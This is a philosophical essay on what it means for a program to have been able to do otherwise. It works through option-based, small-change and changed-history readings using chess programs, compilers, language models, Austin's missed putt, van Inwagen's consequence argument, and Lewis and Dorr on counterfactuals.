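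The result also depends on where we make the cut. If we make it at a person's joints and control them from outside, the person can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would achieve it. If we cut further in, at the nerve signals to the muscles, the muscles' limits apply, so the person can no longer jump over the building but can still ride a unicycle without having learned how. If we cut at an imagined "organ of will" that makes decisions and passes them to the rest of the brain, the person cannot dial the President's secret telephone number, because the rest of the brain doesn't contain it. McCarthy thinks that each of these notions is useful somewhere and that we should not look for a single best one.

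For a compiler, a cut at the very end does not work. If we may write any characters into the output file, the compiler can produce the sonnet, and we are back at a trivial reading. A cut just after the program has compared its options avoids this, because the rest of the program then limits the possible output. The 2005 account gives a reason to cut there, which the 1969 definition does not.

### The same moves from a search and from a table

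A small game shows how far the two definitions differ. Two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile that starts with at most five, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

For each legal move, the first program searches every line of play to the end and records a 1 if the move guarantees a win and a 0 if it does not. It plays the move with the highest score, or the smaller move if the scores are equal. With four counters, taking one leaves three. If the opponent then takes one, the program takes the remaining two, and if the opponent takes two, the program takes the last one. So taking one scores 1. Taking two scores 0 because the opponent can take the remaining two, so the program takes one.

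The second program contains only a table, which lists the moves 1, 2, 1, 1, 2 for piles of one to five counters. With four counters, the program reads the fourth entry and takes one. The two programs make the same move from every pile.

If "could" refers to options the program itself considers, the search program could have taken two counters from the pile of four. It represented the move and gave it a score of 0, and if an engineer had changed this score to 2 before the comparison, the program would have taken two. The table program could not have taken two, because it evaluated no moves during the run with four counters, even though its fifth entry is a 2. An engineer can change the fourth entry to 2, but that means editing the program's text, since the program makes no comparison in which to intervene. The answer is the same for both programs under McAllester's definition, since taking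 two is legal for both, and under the 1969 definition with a cut at the output.

McCarthy drew the same contrast with noughts and crosses. The usual program considers its choices, but the game has so few positions that a table could replace the program without changing the behaviour. Ken Thompson had built such tables for chess endings with five or fewer pieces. McCarthy concluded that whether a system has simple free will in his sense depends on its structure as well as its behaviour.

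Behaviour can still be useful evidence. McCarthy proposed an experiment in which an ape moves a lever to the left or right, and a prize then bounces off six baffles towards either the ape or a rival. Each baffle has two settings, so there are 2⁶ = 64 arrangements. If the ape trains on 32 of them and then succeeds on the other 32 without further practice, we can reasonably conclude that it predicts the bounces, because it cannot have memorised answers it has never seen. (This assumes that no simple rule, such as counting the baffles set to the left, gives the right answer for all 64.) The counter game has no unseen cases, so someone would have to read the code, or notice that the search takes longer as the pile grows.

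The search program and the table make the same moves, but the difference between them matters when the rules change. Suppose that the player who takes the last counter now loses. In the search program, the engineer has to change only the line that determines who has won. The program then plays 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, which is correct wherever a winning move exists. In the table, she has to work out new values for three of the five entries herself. The search program's scores for moves it doesn't make also explain its choice. For example, it took one counter because taking two would have lost. The table may have come from the same reasoning, but that reasoning took place before the run.

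Many search programs save their results to avoid repeating work, which makes them an awkward case between the two programs. Suppose ours searches when it first gets a pile of four, stores the answer, and looks it up the next time. It could have taken two counters the first time but not the second, even though it makes the same move both times. Chess programs often play their first moves from a stored "book" of openings and only then start to search, so a program may have options on move 20 that it lacked on move 3. McCarthy would probably accept this, since he thinks practice does the same to people by replacing comparison with an automatic response. But a commentator who says the program could have opened with a different pawn probably isn't denying that it used its book.

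### "Fizzbin" and "if 1=2"

Joseph Knecht, a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, argued that the explanation was circular because "reachable" means "able to be reached", so Yudkowsky had used one of the words he had promised to avoid. Yudkowsky told him to replace "reachable" with the nonsense word "fizzbin". The planner labels all its actions fizzbin, gives the same label to whatever reliably follows from a fizzbin state, and outputs the recorded actions if the goal gets the label. Transistors can carry out these instructions, which do not mention possibility.

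Knecht objected that this would still leave two sets of states, those that it is possible to label fizzbin and those that it is not, with only possibility to distinguish them. If a second search explained that possibility, we would need a third to explain the possibility in the second. Nick Tarleton answered that there are just states that the algorithm labels and states that it doesn't. This seems right, because the planner is deterministic and so produces one fixed set of labels from a given starting state, which we can find by running it. Another commenter, Cyan, pointed out that people label some physically impossible states as reachable, and that many accidents happen as a result, so having the label cannot be the same as being possible.

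Cyan's point shows that Yudkowsky's account isn't circular, but it also shows that the label alone isn't enough to make a "could" claim true. Someone who tries to jump a ditch and falls short had labelled the far bank as reachable but could not reach it. This is the same problem as the chess program with the impossible king move, and it requires the same further condition, that the action would have happened if the program had selected it. With that condition, "could" depends on both what the program represents and whether that representation is accurate.

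Knecht's other objection was to the words "if I wanted". If determinism is true, he could not have wanted anything else, and a conditional whose first half cannot be true is often counted as automatically true. He therefore asked how "I could reach X if I wanted" differs from "I could reach X if 1=2". Tarleton replied that "I" is vague enough for us to imagine someone who is still Knecht but has different wants, whereas we can't imagine 1 being equal to 2. Yudkowsky answered that the only difference is that we see at once that 1 is not 2, but don't know which decision is the determined one until we have made it.

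When a chess program evaluates castling, it makes the move on a stored copy of the board and leaves everything else as it was. The king and rook are on their new squares, and the opponent's queen is still where it was. Yudkowsky, in a reply to Knecht, compares this method to "surgery on causal graphs", another name for intervention. Assuming that 1=2 gives no such definite result, because in ordinary logic every statement follows from it, including both "I win" and "I lose". This difference does not depend on ignorance of the program's move. An engineer who has already computed that the program will not castle can still see the difference, so she still has a use for saying that it could have castled. The difference is harder to preserve in programs that can prove in advance what their own output will be.

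### What a faster search leaves out

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a different problem in the same discussion. We regard many actions as possible even though our minds never list them, such as jumping off a cliff in a clown suit. Clever algorithms are fast because they avoid unnecessary work, so they list very few alternatives. If options are whatever the algorithm examines, a slow algorithm that examines everything would seem to have more possibilities open to it than a fast one. Aaronson thought that Yudkowsky needed a space of possible states that does not depend on the algorithm searching it.

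Whether we count moves or continuations as options matters when we compare chess programs. Suppose a program has 30 legal moves and its opponent has 30 replies to each. A full search two moves deep examines 900 positions. A program that uses alpha-beta pruning, a common shortcut, stops examining a move once one reply proves it worse than a move already found. In the best case, it examines all 30 replies to its first move and one reply to each of the other 29, for a total of 59 positions. It still chooses an equally good move. Both programs evaluate all 30 of their own moves, so they have the same options for the next move, but the full search examines 841 continuations that the other does not.

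Other shortcuts affect the program's own moves. McCarthy mentions chess programs that go down a list of moves and may choose the first that is good enough for some objective. Suppose such a program tries knight moves before castling, and the first knight move is good enough. It never evaluates castling, so castling was not an option on that run. If a programmer puts castling first and it turns out not to be good enough, the program plays the same knight move, but now it could have castled. The commentator probably did not mean this.

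People also consider only some of the moves available to them. One commenter on *Does a Chess Program have Free Will?*, an International Master, recalled telling McAllester that he usually considers two or three moves. McAllester could not believe that the number was so low. If only the moves a player considers count as options, the master has fewer options than a beginner who considers ten, though he could surely have played any of those ten. The master suspected that he rejected the other moves without noticing, but nothing guarantees that every unconsidered move gets even that much attention.

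Aaronson's suggestion avoids these results by counting every action the program can represent as an option, whether or not a particular search reaches it. In chess, the options would be all the moves that the program's legal-move code can generate. The fast and slow programs would then have the same options, and castling would count regardless of the search order. But the view was attractive because it was tied to the actual run, and this change would weaken that tie. Saying that the program could have castled would now mean that it would have evaluated castling if it had searched longer or in a different order. That is a counterfactual about the program, and we would have to decide which changes to the search are small enough to count.

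### Planets and pebbles

Some readers of Yudkowsky have objected that a planet would also qualify. Physicists can calculate its path by assigning a quantity called the action to each path it might take between two points. Slightly varying the actual path makes almost no difference to this quantity, so one could say that the planet "evaluates" the alternatives and "prefers" one of them. Even a pebble obeys laws that determine what it would do in other circumstances, and if that is enough to have options, then everything has them.

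The alternative paths exist only in the physicist's model. She can compare ten or a thousand, and nothing in the planet corresponds to the difference. She can also calculate the same orbit step by step from the forces on the planet, without considering any other path, so the planet's motion gives us no reason to think the planet compares paths. The search program, by contrast, stores the score of 0 for taking two counters in the computer's memory, whether or not anyone looks, and changing that score changes the move the program makes.

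A critic could invent a code that translates the vibrations of a pebble's atoms into chess scores, but would have to work out the scores first, fit the code to them, and extend it for every new position. Pushing an atom would not change any move, so the pebble, like the planet, fails the test of changing a score and seeing whether the output changes. The test is harder to apply to brains and neural networks, where it may be unclear which part, if any, holds the score of an alternative.

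### Compilers and language models

A compiler can pass this test. Suppose that, to translate a multiplication by 8, it looks up the running times of two candidate instructions on the target processor, finds 1 for the shift and 3 for the multiply, and outputs the faster one. It has represented both instructions and compared a consequence of each, the running time of the finished program. If an engineer changes the 3 to a 0, the compiler outputs the multiply instead. So it could have output the multiply, for the same reason that greedy John could have taken the $1 million, but it could not have output anything that was never a candidate.

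Suppose the compiler's makers notice that the shift always wins for powers of two. To save time, they replace the comparison with a fixed rule, like the one in LLVM. The compiler still turns the multiplication by 8 into a shift and outputs multiply instructions for other constants, but when it handles the 8, it no longer has the multiply instruction as an option. Looking at the compiler's options therefore gives the right verdict on the sonnet in both versions, but on the multiply instruction only in the first. Since most programmers would say the same thing about both compilers, they must have something besides options in mind.

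Language models fit the definition in a limited way. When the answers about Feynman diverged, the model had scores for both "Queens" and "New York", and raising the score of "New York" would have changed the answer. In this sense it could have written "New York". But it also scored every other token in its vocabulary, so by the same standard each of them was an option, however absurd. The scores also measure how well a token continues the text, and the model can score a token without computing what would follow from choosing it.

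A model need not represent a longer alternative output as a whole at any point. When it gives a wrong answer to a mathematical problem, it may have scored the first word of a correct proof, but it scores later words only as continuations of the text it has actually produced. If a model writes out its reasoning, mentions two methods of proof and gives reasons for choosing one, the other looks more like an option. Whether it was one depends on whether the comparison affected the choice, which an engineer can test by editing the reasoning and letting the model continue. Even if it did, the model compared methods, not finished proofs, so it may have considered a method that it could not have carried out. It may also be able to write a proof by a method that it never considered.

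## Small changes in starting conditions

A program may be able to produce an output that it never evaluated as an option, so a list of the options it evaluated can leave out some of what it could have done. On another approach, the small-change reading, a program could have done X if some starting condition close to the actual one leads to X, regardless of how the program arrived at its output. Philosophers first developed this idea for people and debated it mostly through the example of a missed putt.

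### The missed putt

The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin rejected Moore's conditional reading of "could have". In a footnote to his lecture *Ifs and Cans* (1956), he imagines missing a very short putt and kicking himself because he could have holed it. He means that he could have holed it in "conditions as they precisely were". He doesn't mean that he would have holed it in other conditions, or if he had tried, because he did try. He adds that further experiments may confirm his belief.

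If determinism is true, those exact conditions lead to a miss every time. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *Elbow Room* (1984) that this shouldn't trouble anyone, because nobody has a use for knowing what would happen in exactly repeated circumstances. A person is never in exactly the same state twice, if only because she remembers the first time. People who ask whether someone could have done otherwise usually want to know what to expect from him in future, or what to change, and they would learn neither from an exact repetition.

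An engineer, unlike a golfer, can restore a program's whole starting condition and run it again. Engineers often do this when debugging, to see how the program produces its output. They already know what the output will be, so the repetition doesn't help them find out what else the program might do.

In *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?*, Taylor and Dennett (2010) apply this argument to Austin's footnote. If Austin puts down more balls and tries again, his grip, the wind and the grass will all be slightly different. The new putts are evidence about the missed one only if "could" covers slightly different conditions, so he cannot rely on them while insisting that conditions be precisely as they were.

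On Taylor and Dennett's account, "Austin could have holed the putt" is true if he holes it in at least one world in some set *X* of possible worlds. *X* has to be fairly narrow. If it includes worlds in which years of lessons have made Austin a champion, the claim comes out true even if he is actually a hopeless golfer. But Taylor and Dennett see no good reason to make *X* so narrow that it contains only worlds identical to ours in the moments before the putt.

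They don't give an exact rule for choosing *X*. For "would" statements, such as "if you had tripped Arthur, he would have fallen", they offer loose guidelines. *X* should contain worlds where you trip him and worlds where you don't, worlds where he falls and worlds where he stays upright, and all of these worlds should otherwise be very similar to ours. We can't use the same guidelines for "could", because requiring *X* to contain a world where Austin holes the putt would make the claim true of any golfer. So we have to choose *X* before we check whether it contains a success.

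### Two chess programs

Taylor and Dennett illustrate their view with two chess programs that play each other repeatedly on one computer. The games vary because the programs use pseudo-random numbers. But they point out, in a passage quoted in Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?*, that if you restarted the computer and ran everything again, you would get exactly the same series of games.

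Dennett retold the example in his book *Freedom Evolves* (2003). In it, one of the programs, A, loses a game that it would have won by castling. If we replay the game exactly, A never castles. Similar positions in A's other games are more informative. If A often searches a little further in such positions, finds that castling is strong and castles, this supports the claim that it could have castled here too. Changing a single bit of a pseudo-random number might even have made it castle in the game it lost.

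The chess program whose makers gave castling too low a score did evaluate castling, so castling was one of its options. But no change of seed or position leads it to castle, so on the small-change reading it could not have castled. This answer seems closer to what a chess player would want to know about the program.

Information Philosopher, a website that defends the importance of real chance, objects that pseudo-random numbers are a poor substitute for it. A chess computer that took its numbers from a Geiger counter would not repeat its games after a restart. This is true, but if someone recorded the counter's pulses and fed them in again, the games would be the same. A's move depends on the number it receives, not on where the number came from, so the Geiger counter does not make A any better at finding the right moment to castle. The source would matter against an opponent who knew the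 pseudo-random generator's seed and could work out A's moves in advance.

### Has the subject changed?

Steward (2006), in *Determinism and Inevitability*, objects that Dennett's answer may be irrelevant to the original worry. People who fear determinism want to know what they could have done in the actual situation, but he tells them what they might have done in a slightly different one. She thinks he should explain why this would reassure them.

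Fischer (2003), reviewing *Freedom Evolves*, makes a similar complaint, although he agrees with Dennett that people can be morally responsible in a deterministic world. Dennett had challenged his opponents to say why anyone should care about what is possible in exactly the same circumstances. Fischer answers that we picture the paths open to us as all branching off from one fixed past. On this picture, our freedom is a power to add to that past while the laws of nature stay the same, and a benefit on some path matters to our decision only if we can "get there from here". Fischer finds the alternative picture, in which each path has its own slightly different past, "as unintuitive as it is unlovely". On that picture, we can't get to most of the paths from here.

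This complaint seems fair from the point of view of someone deciding what to do. Dennett's nearby worlds don't give the golfer standing over the ball a way to get a different result from his actual conditions. But the person who asks what a program could have done is usually someone else, such as a tester who will run it again from other starting conditions and wants to know what happens from nearby ones. The small-change reading wouldn't help her determine whether the program was free in Fischer's sense.

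Steward also argues, on grounds unrelated to freedom, that looking at nearby worlds never shows what someone could have done, in the sense of having the ability to do it. Consider "Austin could have holed that putt if that duck hadn't quacked", and imagine nearby worlds without the quack. If Austin holes the putt in all of them, we learn that he would have holed it. If he holes it in most of them, he very likely would have. If he holes it in some of them, he might have, which can be true of someone with no skill at golf. But suppose the quack gave Austin the idea of trying the putt. Without it he probably wouldn't have holed the putt, because he wouldn't have tried, yet he still could have. Counting the nearby worlds in which he *could* have holed it doesn't help, because we would need more worlds to decide which ones to count.

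On Steward's view, "Austin could have holed it" just means that he had a certain ability at the time. He was a good golfer on good form, the putt was short and the winds were light. Similarly, a driver who regrets turning right can say that she could have turned left, because nothing was blocking the road and no sign prohibited it. Both statements are about the actual world, so Steward thinks Austin could have holed the putt even in exactly the same conditions.

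She seems right that "might have" is too weak for ability. But a program's text already determines what it would do from all other starting conditions, and an engineer can read that text now. A claim about nearby starting conditions is therefore also a claim about the actual program, so the contrast between the actual world and nearby ones is less sharp for a program. We still need an account of which pattern of results from nearby starting conditions amounts to an ability.

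### A row and a block

Steward and Dennett both discuss the Game of Life, a deterministic program invented by the mathematician John Conway. It runs on a grid where each cell is on or off and has eight neighbours. At every step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three on is on at the next step, and every other cell is off. Steward concludes that a world like this may contain no alternative possibilities, but that ours does.

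On the small-change reading, Conway's Game of Life contains some alternative possibilities and lacks others. Suppose the only change we allow is switching off one cell of the starting pattern. Three cells in a row, alone on the grid, flip between horizontal and vertical forever, but if we switch off any one of them, the grid is empty after one step, so the row could have vanished. Four cells in a square block never change. The block could not have vanished, because a cell we switch off has three neighbours on and comes back at the next step, while the other three each have two neighbours on and stay on.

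Steward could accept this. She distinguishes outcomes that are inevitable from one exact starting state from those that are inevitable from all similar starting states. The row's survival is inevitable only in the first sense, while the block's is inevitable in both. Although both patterns last when nobody interferes, the distinction is useful to anyone who wants to build patterns that last.

### How different is different enough?

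In the discussion under Yudkowsky's essay, Michael Vassar wrote that a person would obviously have acted differently if he had been a sufficiently different system. Whether someone runs from a burning orphanage might depend on a single neuron, or changing his action might require ten billion of his hundred trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, to be more than 12% stronger. Getting him to jump off a cliff might require removing his optic nerve.

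Vassar concluded from this that if a decision could have gone the other way without the person being very different, then in one important sense the person is not to blame for it, because the nearby alternative is evidence that the decision had little to do with them. This conflicts with Dennett's use of the chess programs, which takes a nearby success as evidence that A can find the right move. Either inference can be right, depending on whether the actual result or the alternative is the exception among similar cases.

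Vassar's changes are to the brain itself, so they are more like changes to a program's text or a model's weights than to its input. The two kinds of change would be hard to separate in a brain, but in a program we can hold the text fixed and vary only the starting condition.

Tom McCabe, who had described the table wired to a detonator, added that "could" makes sense only if we limit the initial conditions to a subset chosen in advance. The claim that there couldn't be four apples on the wired table is true only if we exclude states in which someone has disabled the detonator. He treated Yudkowsky's two statements about heart attacks in the same way. "I could have a heart attack at any time" allows changes outside the mind, such as a clot in an artery. "I could have a heart attack any time I wanted to" allows changes in what the mind does, and is false of most people only if we exclude states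 in which a mad scientist has wired them up overnight.

A limit of this kind also answers poke's complaint that it is empty to say Mars could be elsewhere if Mars were different. The claim is empty if any difference is allowed, but not if we allow only changes of up to one kilometre in Mars's position this morning. If Mars had been a kilometre further along its orbit then, it would be about a kilometre further along tonight. So Mars could have been slightly ahead of where it is, but not on the other side of the Sun. We need celestial mechanics to work this out, so the claim doesn't depend on ignorance of it.

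### The definition

Taylor and Dennett say that their notion of similarity is vague and that this vagueness belongs to counterfactual thinking. With programs, we can be exact. Let *f* be a deterministic program and *s* its actual starting condition. Let *d* be a measure of the distance between starting conditions, and let *e* be the largest distance we allow. Then:

*f* could have done X from *s* if and only if there is a starting condition *s*′ such that *d*(*s*, *s*′) ≤ *e* and *f*(*s*′) is X.

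Here X may be one particular output or a kind of output, such as any move that castles. If *e* is 0, we allow only the actual start, and the program could not have done anything else. If *e* has no limit, the program could have done anything it does from some possible start. For a program that copies its input, that is nearly everything. These are the two trivial readings, and other values of *e* give readings between them. Raising *e* can turn a false "could" claim true but cannot turn a true one false. Instead of choosing an *e*, we can report the smallest distance at which X appears.

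For the compiler, we can count the characters of source code that someone would have to insert, delete or replace. Changing the constant from 8 to 522 takes three such edits and produces a multiply instruction. Pasting in a sonnet takes several hundred. Any limit between these matches programmers' judgments without a special rule against copying. A low limit is safer, though, because if the sonnet is already in a file on the programmer's disk, a few dozen characters are enough to tell a modern C compiler to copy it into the finished program.

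The definition measures the distance between starts and ignores how different the runs become afterwards. This avoids a problem that the philosopher Kit Fine raised in 1975 for David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals. It seems true that if Nixon had pressed the button, a nuclear war would have started. But a world where he presses it and a broken wire prevents the war is much more like ours than a world with a nuclear war. If we measured similarity over the whole course of events, we would have to say that there would have been no war. In chess, changing one bit of the seed can lead to a completely different game, but the definition still counts it as a one-bit change. The definition also leaves open how the altered start came about, so it avoids Lewis's question of how much of the past to hold fixed.

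A stronger version requires X from most of the nearby starts:

In the strong sense, *f* could have done X from *s* if and only if *f*(*s*′) is X for more than half of the starts *s*′ with *d*(*s*, *s*′) ≤ *e*.

This separates Austin from the hopeless golfer. Both missed and would have holed the putt with some slightly different swings, but only Austin would have holed it with most of them. The drawback is that at most one of several rival outputs can pass. A program that picks at random among 30 chess moves could not, in the strong sense, have played any particular one of them. Steward would say that we have replaced "could have" with "would very likely have", and for this program she seems to be right.

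### A number far from the boundary

A program reports whether a number is at least 1000. It reports "yes" for 1003 and for 2⁴⁰, which is about 1.1 trillion. Could it have reported "no" in either case?

If *d* is the ordinary difference between two numbers, the nearest number to 1003 that gets a "no" is 999, which is 4 away. For 2⁴⁰, the distance is more than a trillion. With a limit of 10, the program could have reported "no" for 1003 but not for 2⁴⁰.

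But a computer stores numbers as bits, so we could also count how many bits have to change. In binary, 1003 is 1111101011. Changing the fourth digit from the right to 0 subtracts 8 and gives 995. The binary form of 2⁴⁰ is a 1 followed by forty 0s. Changing the 1 to 0 gives 0, and the program reports "no". So both numbers are one bit away from the other answer.

Distances in bits can also change abruptly. The number 2⁴⁰ − 1 is forty 1s in binary. To get below 1000, we have to clear the thirty highest, which leaves 1023, and then one more. So subtracting 1 from 2⁴⁰ increases the distance from one flip to 31, even though it brings the number closer to 1000.

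A "could" claim about the program is incomplete until we say what might have varied, because that determines which distance to use. If the numbers come from a scale that may be off by a few grams, we can use the ordinary difference to judge which answers to rely on. If radiation might flip bits in a satellite's memory, we should count bits. If someone types the numbers by hand and sometimes leaves out a digit, we need a third measure, on which 1003 is one slip away from a "no" and 2⁴⁰ is nine slips away (leaving 0995, for example).

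Under the stronger version, the program could not have reported "no" for either number, because most nearby starts still lead to "yes". If the program stores each number in 64 bits, with none reserved for a minus sign, there are 64 ways to flip one bit. Six of these flips change the answer for 1003, and one changes it for 2⁴⁰.

These verdicts don't measure how good the program is at its job. It can tell large numbers from small ones whether it is processing 2⁴⁰ or 1003. An answer is hard to change when the input is far from the boundary, but the program still has the capability to give the other answer when the input is small.

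### Sensitive to everything

A program can also be very close to a different output without having any relevant capability. One example is a program that computes a hash of a 64-bit number and outputs only the last bit. A hash function is a fixed procedure that turns an input of any length into a string of bits, 256 of them in the widely used SHA-256. Its designers want each small change in the input to alter about half of those bits, without any pattern that people could exploit.

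About half of the 64 possible single-bit changes to the number will alter the output. If the changes behave like independent coin tosses, the chance that none of them alters it is 1 in 2⁶⁴. So whenever the program outputs 0, it could almost certainly have output 1, even with the smallest possible limit on *e*. But if someone wanted a 1, nothing in the program would help produce it. Vassar had this sort of case in mind, where an alternative is close by but we can learn little from the result about the system that produced it.

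Requiring most nearby starts to produce X doesn't solve the problem. By the same coin-toss calculation, more than 32 of the 64 changes alter the output for about 45% of numbers. For those numbers, the program could have output the other bit even in the strong sense, and arbitrary details of the hash determine which numbers they are.

Both programs' outputs depend on their inputs, but the hash program's output matches nothing anyone wants, even though it depends on every part of the input, while the threshold program's output changes exactly where the right answer changes. To define capability, we therefore need sensitivity plus a standard for which output is wanted from each starting condition. We can write the starting condition as a pair (*g*, *r*), where *g* is the part that determines the wanted output *w*(*g*), such as a request or a chess position, and *r* is everything else, such as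 the seed. The program has the capability to the extent that its output *f*(*g*, *r*) equals *w*(*g*) across a stated range of values for *g* and *r*. It should be sensitive to *g*, because different requests need different outputs, and insensitive to *r*.

For the threshold program, *g* is the number, there is no *r*, and the output is always right. The hash program, used for the same job with 1 read as "yes" and 0 as "no", is right about half the time. The range has to include requests that call for different outputs, because a program that always prints "yes" would pass a test that used only numbers above 1000.

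We also have to choose *w* without looking at what the program does. Any program is completely reliable at producing its own output, just as the hash program is at computing the last bit of a hash. If we let *w* be whatever *f* returns, then every program is capable of everything it does, and "capable" is again meaningless. The request also mustn't contain the answer, unless we are interested in copying. For language models, it therefore matters whether a changed prompt only rephrases the task or supplies part of the solution.

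This gives Steward's notion of ability a counterpart in programs. Austin wanted to hole the putt, and with most small changes to his swing and the wind, he would have. The duck example is no longer a problem, because we hold fixed that Austin is trying to hole the putt and vary only the other conditions.

Suppose we rerun program A from the same position in the game it lost, using a thousand different seeds. If it castles with 900 of them, and also plays the right move with most seeds in similar positions where castling would be a mistake, then it was capable of finding the move and had an unlucky seed. If it castles with only 30, it still could have castled on the small-change reading, since one of those seeds may differ from the actual one by a single bit. But a win with one of those seeds would have been a fluke.

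## Different outputs through a different past

On the changed-history reading, a program could have done X if a different past, such as other decisions by its makers, would have led it to do X. The chess program with the mistaken castling score never castles, whatever the seed or position, but it would sometimes have castled if its makers had chosen a better score. This reading needs a limit on which pasts count, because almost any output would have followed from some past. Philosophers have argued about such limits for people, mostly in reply to an argument that nobody in a deterministic world could have acted otherwise.

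### The judge's hand

Van Inwagen (1975), in *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism*, imagines a judge who can save a condemned criminal by raising his right hand at a certain time. Nobody has tied up, drugged or pressured the judge. He deliberates calmly and keeps his hand down, and the criminal dies.

Let *P* be a complete description of the world at that time, *P*₀ a complete description of the world at some moment before the judge was born, and *L* all the laws of physics combined. Someone can "render a statement false" if he has the power to bring about conditions in which it is false. For example, a man who could have reached Chicago by midnight could have rendered false the statement that he didn't. The consequence argument, as philosophers now call it, has six premises and a conclusion:

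1. If determinism is true, *P*₀ and *L* together entail *P*.
2. If the judge had raised his hand, *P* would be false.
3. Given (2), if the judge could have raised his hand, he could have rendered *P* false.
4. If he could have rendered *P* false, and *P*₀ and *L* together entail *P*, then he could have rendered the combination of *P*₀ and *L* false.
5. If he could have rendered that combination false, he could have rendered *L* false.
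6. He could not have rendered *L* false.
7. So if determinism is true, he could not have raised his hand.

Premise (1) follows from the definition of determinism. Premises (2) and (3) hold because a complete description of the world includes the position of the judge's hand. Premise (4) holds because, if a statement entails *P*, anything that makes *P* false also makes that statement false.

Van Inwagen supports premise (5) with an example, the statement that the Spanish Armada was defeated in 1588 and that he never visits Alaska. He can't do anything about the Armada, so he can make the whole statement false only if he can visit Alaska. Likewise, the judge can't do anything about *P*₀, so he can make the conjunction of *P*₀ and *L* false only if he can make *L* false.

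For premise (6), van Inwagen supposes that nothing ever travels faster than light, but that a physicist could build an accelerator that would push protons to twice that speed. She never builds it because it costs too much. "Nothing travels faster than light" is then true, but it isn't a law of physics, because she could have run an experiment that would have refuted it. If anyone has the power to falsify a statement, even by raising a hand, the statement is not a law.

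The argument does not require the judge to be a person. If we substitute a program's starting condition for *P*₀ and its text for *L*, and assume that the program can alter neither, it follows that no deterministic program could have given a different output. This gives us an argument for the trivial reading, on which every "could have" claim about a program is false.

### Two ways to break a law

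David Lewis replied in *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* (1981) that premises (5) and (6) are never both true in the same sense. As Nelson explains Lewis's distinction, someone can break a law in the strong sense if he can do something that itself breaches the law or causes a breach. He can break a law in the weak sense if he can do something such that, if he did it, some actual law would not have held.

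Lewis thought that if the judge had raised his hand, a tiny breach of the actual laws would have come shortly before, perhaps a neuron firing in the judge's brain in violation of those laws. The judge would then have decided to raise his hand and done so in accordance with the laws. His act would neither have been the breach nor have caused it. So he could have broken a law in the weak sense, which makes premise (6) false in that sense. Lewis agreed that nobody can break a law in the strong sense.

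Premise (5) fails in the strong sense, though. A raised hand contradicts *P*₀ and *L* together, because they jointly entail that the hand stays down. But it contradicts neither alone, since both the laws and the state of the world before the judge's birth allow people to raise their hands. Dorr (2016) points out in *Against Counterfactual Miracles* that an event can be inconsistent with two statements together without being inconsistent with either. This is hard to see in the Armada example, because a visit to Alaska contradicts half of the combined statement by itself.

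Helen Beebee objected that the breach might be the decision itself. In her example, as Nelson describes it, she sits at a property auction and decides not to raise her hand for a higher bid. Lewis wanted the imagined course of events to match the actual one for as long as possible, and the match would last longest if the laws failed at the moment of her decision. But then deciding to bid would have been a law-breaking act, and she would have had the power to perform one, which Lewis said nobody has. Nelson answers that it is a conceptual truth that people can't perform such acts, so a world in which someone performs one is further from ours than a world with an earlier breach. This seems to assume what Lewis needed to show, because the objection was that his theory permits such worlds. Beebee (2018), in *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, still defends Lewis against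 van Inwagen, but thinks he needs a broadly conditional account of abilities to answer the objection. Such an account would have to deal with the case of Larry and the red candy.

### A small breach or a different past

Determinism raises a problem for counterfactuals as well as for claims about ability. Dorr's example is a reader who might have blinked once more while reading a sentence. In a deterministic world, the distant past and the laws of nature together entail exactly how many times she blinked. If both would have stayed the same had she blinked once more, then she would have blinked the same number of times even if she had blinked once more, which is absurd. So either the distant past or the laws would have been different, although it is natural to think that neither would have been.

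Lewis proposed in 1979 that history would have run exactly as it did until shortly before the blink, when a small "miracle", a slight departure from the actual laws, would have set the blink in motion. The actual laws would have held from then on. Dorr instead keeps the laws without exception and lets the past differ all the way back, but only in microscopic respects. The reader would have had the same childhood and the same breakfast, but some particles would have been in slightly different places.

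Lewis doubted that such a past exists, because small differences tend to grow into large ones. Dorr replies that, in our best deterministic theories, a second world will stay as close as we like to the actual one for any finite length of time if its initial state is close enough. The growth of small differences also helps Dorr's case, because worlds that have been almost identical until now will soon diverge in many directions. Whenever someone spins a roulette wheel, for example, we have good reason to think that, for each number, some world matches ours very closely until the spin and ends with the ball on that number. Dorr admits exceptions. If a large comet had hit Washington yesterday, its path would have had to be visibly different for weeks or perhaps years beforehand.

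Dorr's main argument against the miracles concerns Frank, a philosopher of physics who has spent his career defending a law that is true and deterministic. At one debate, nobody has put a glass of water on his lectern. On Lewis's account, if someone had put one there, the law would have been false, so Frank's career would have been devoted to a mistake. This sounds wrong. Dorr's own view has a similar consequence for Lavinia, who has spent her career defending the claim that the first million years of history, together with the laws, rule out a glass on her lectern on this occasion. If someone had put a glass there, her career would have been devoted to a mistake. But this is much easier to accept, because her claim is about that very lectern.

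Both philosophers set aside backtracking, a looser way of talking that reasons from a supposed event back to its likely cause. Suppose Fred is at the edge of a roof with no net below. One onlooker says that if he had jumped, he would have died. Another says that Fred isn't suicidal and would have jumped only if there had been a net, so he would have lived. The second onlooker is backtracking. Each statement seems true in its own conversation. Holguín and Teitel argue in *On the plurality of counterfactuals* that the whole debate about miracles depends on underestimating how much counterfactuals vary with context.

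With programs, this flexibility is less of a problem because we can say exactly what we are changing. The program text corresponds to the laws, and the starting condition to the distant past. Lewis's miracle is then an intervention in the middle of a run that makes the program depart from its text once and follow it from then on. Dorr's approach corresponds to running the same text from a different starting condition. The small-change reading is therefore closer to Dorr's view than to Lewis's, although it has to use a distance measure to limit how different the starting condition can be, where Dorr uses "microscopic".

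### A bet on the past

The choice between a different past and a breach of the laws can affect what someone should do. The philosopher Arif Ahmed showed this with bets that challenge causal decision theory, which tells people to choose the action they expect would have the best results. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Suzie must accept one of two bets on a statement *P*. She signals her choice by raising or lowering her hand, and she is certain that determinism is true. *P* is the statement that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws, determined that she would now lower her hand.

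| | *P* is true | *P* is false |
|---|---|---|
| Suzie raises her hand | She wins $10 | She loses $1 |
| Suzie lowers her hand | She wins $1 | She loses $10 |

If Suzie lowers her hand, the past determined that she would, so *P* is true and she wins $1. If she raises it, *P* is false and she loses $1. She can work this out before she chooses, and it seems obvious that she should lower her hand. Everyone Ahmed asked in seminars and pubs agreed.

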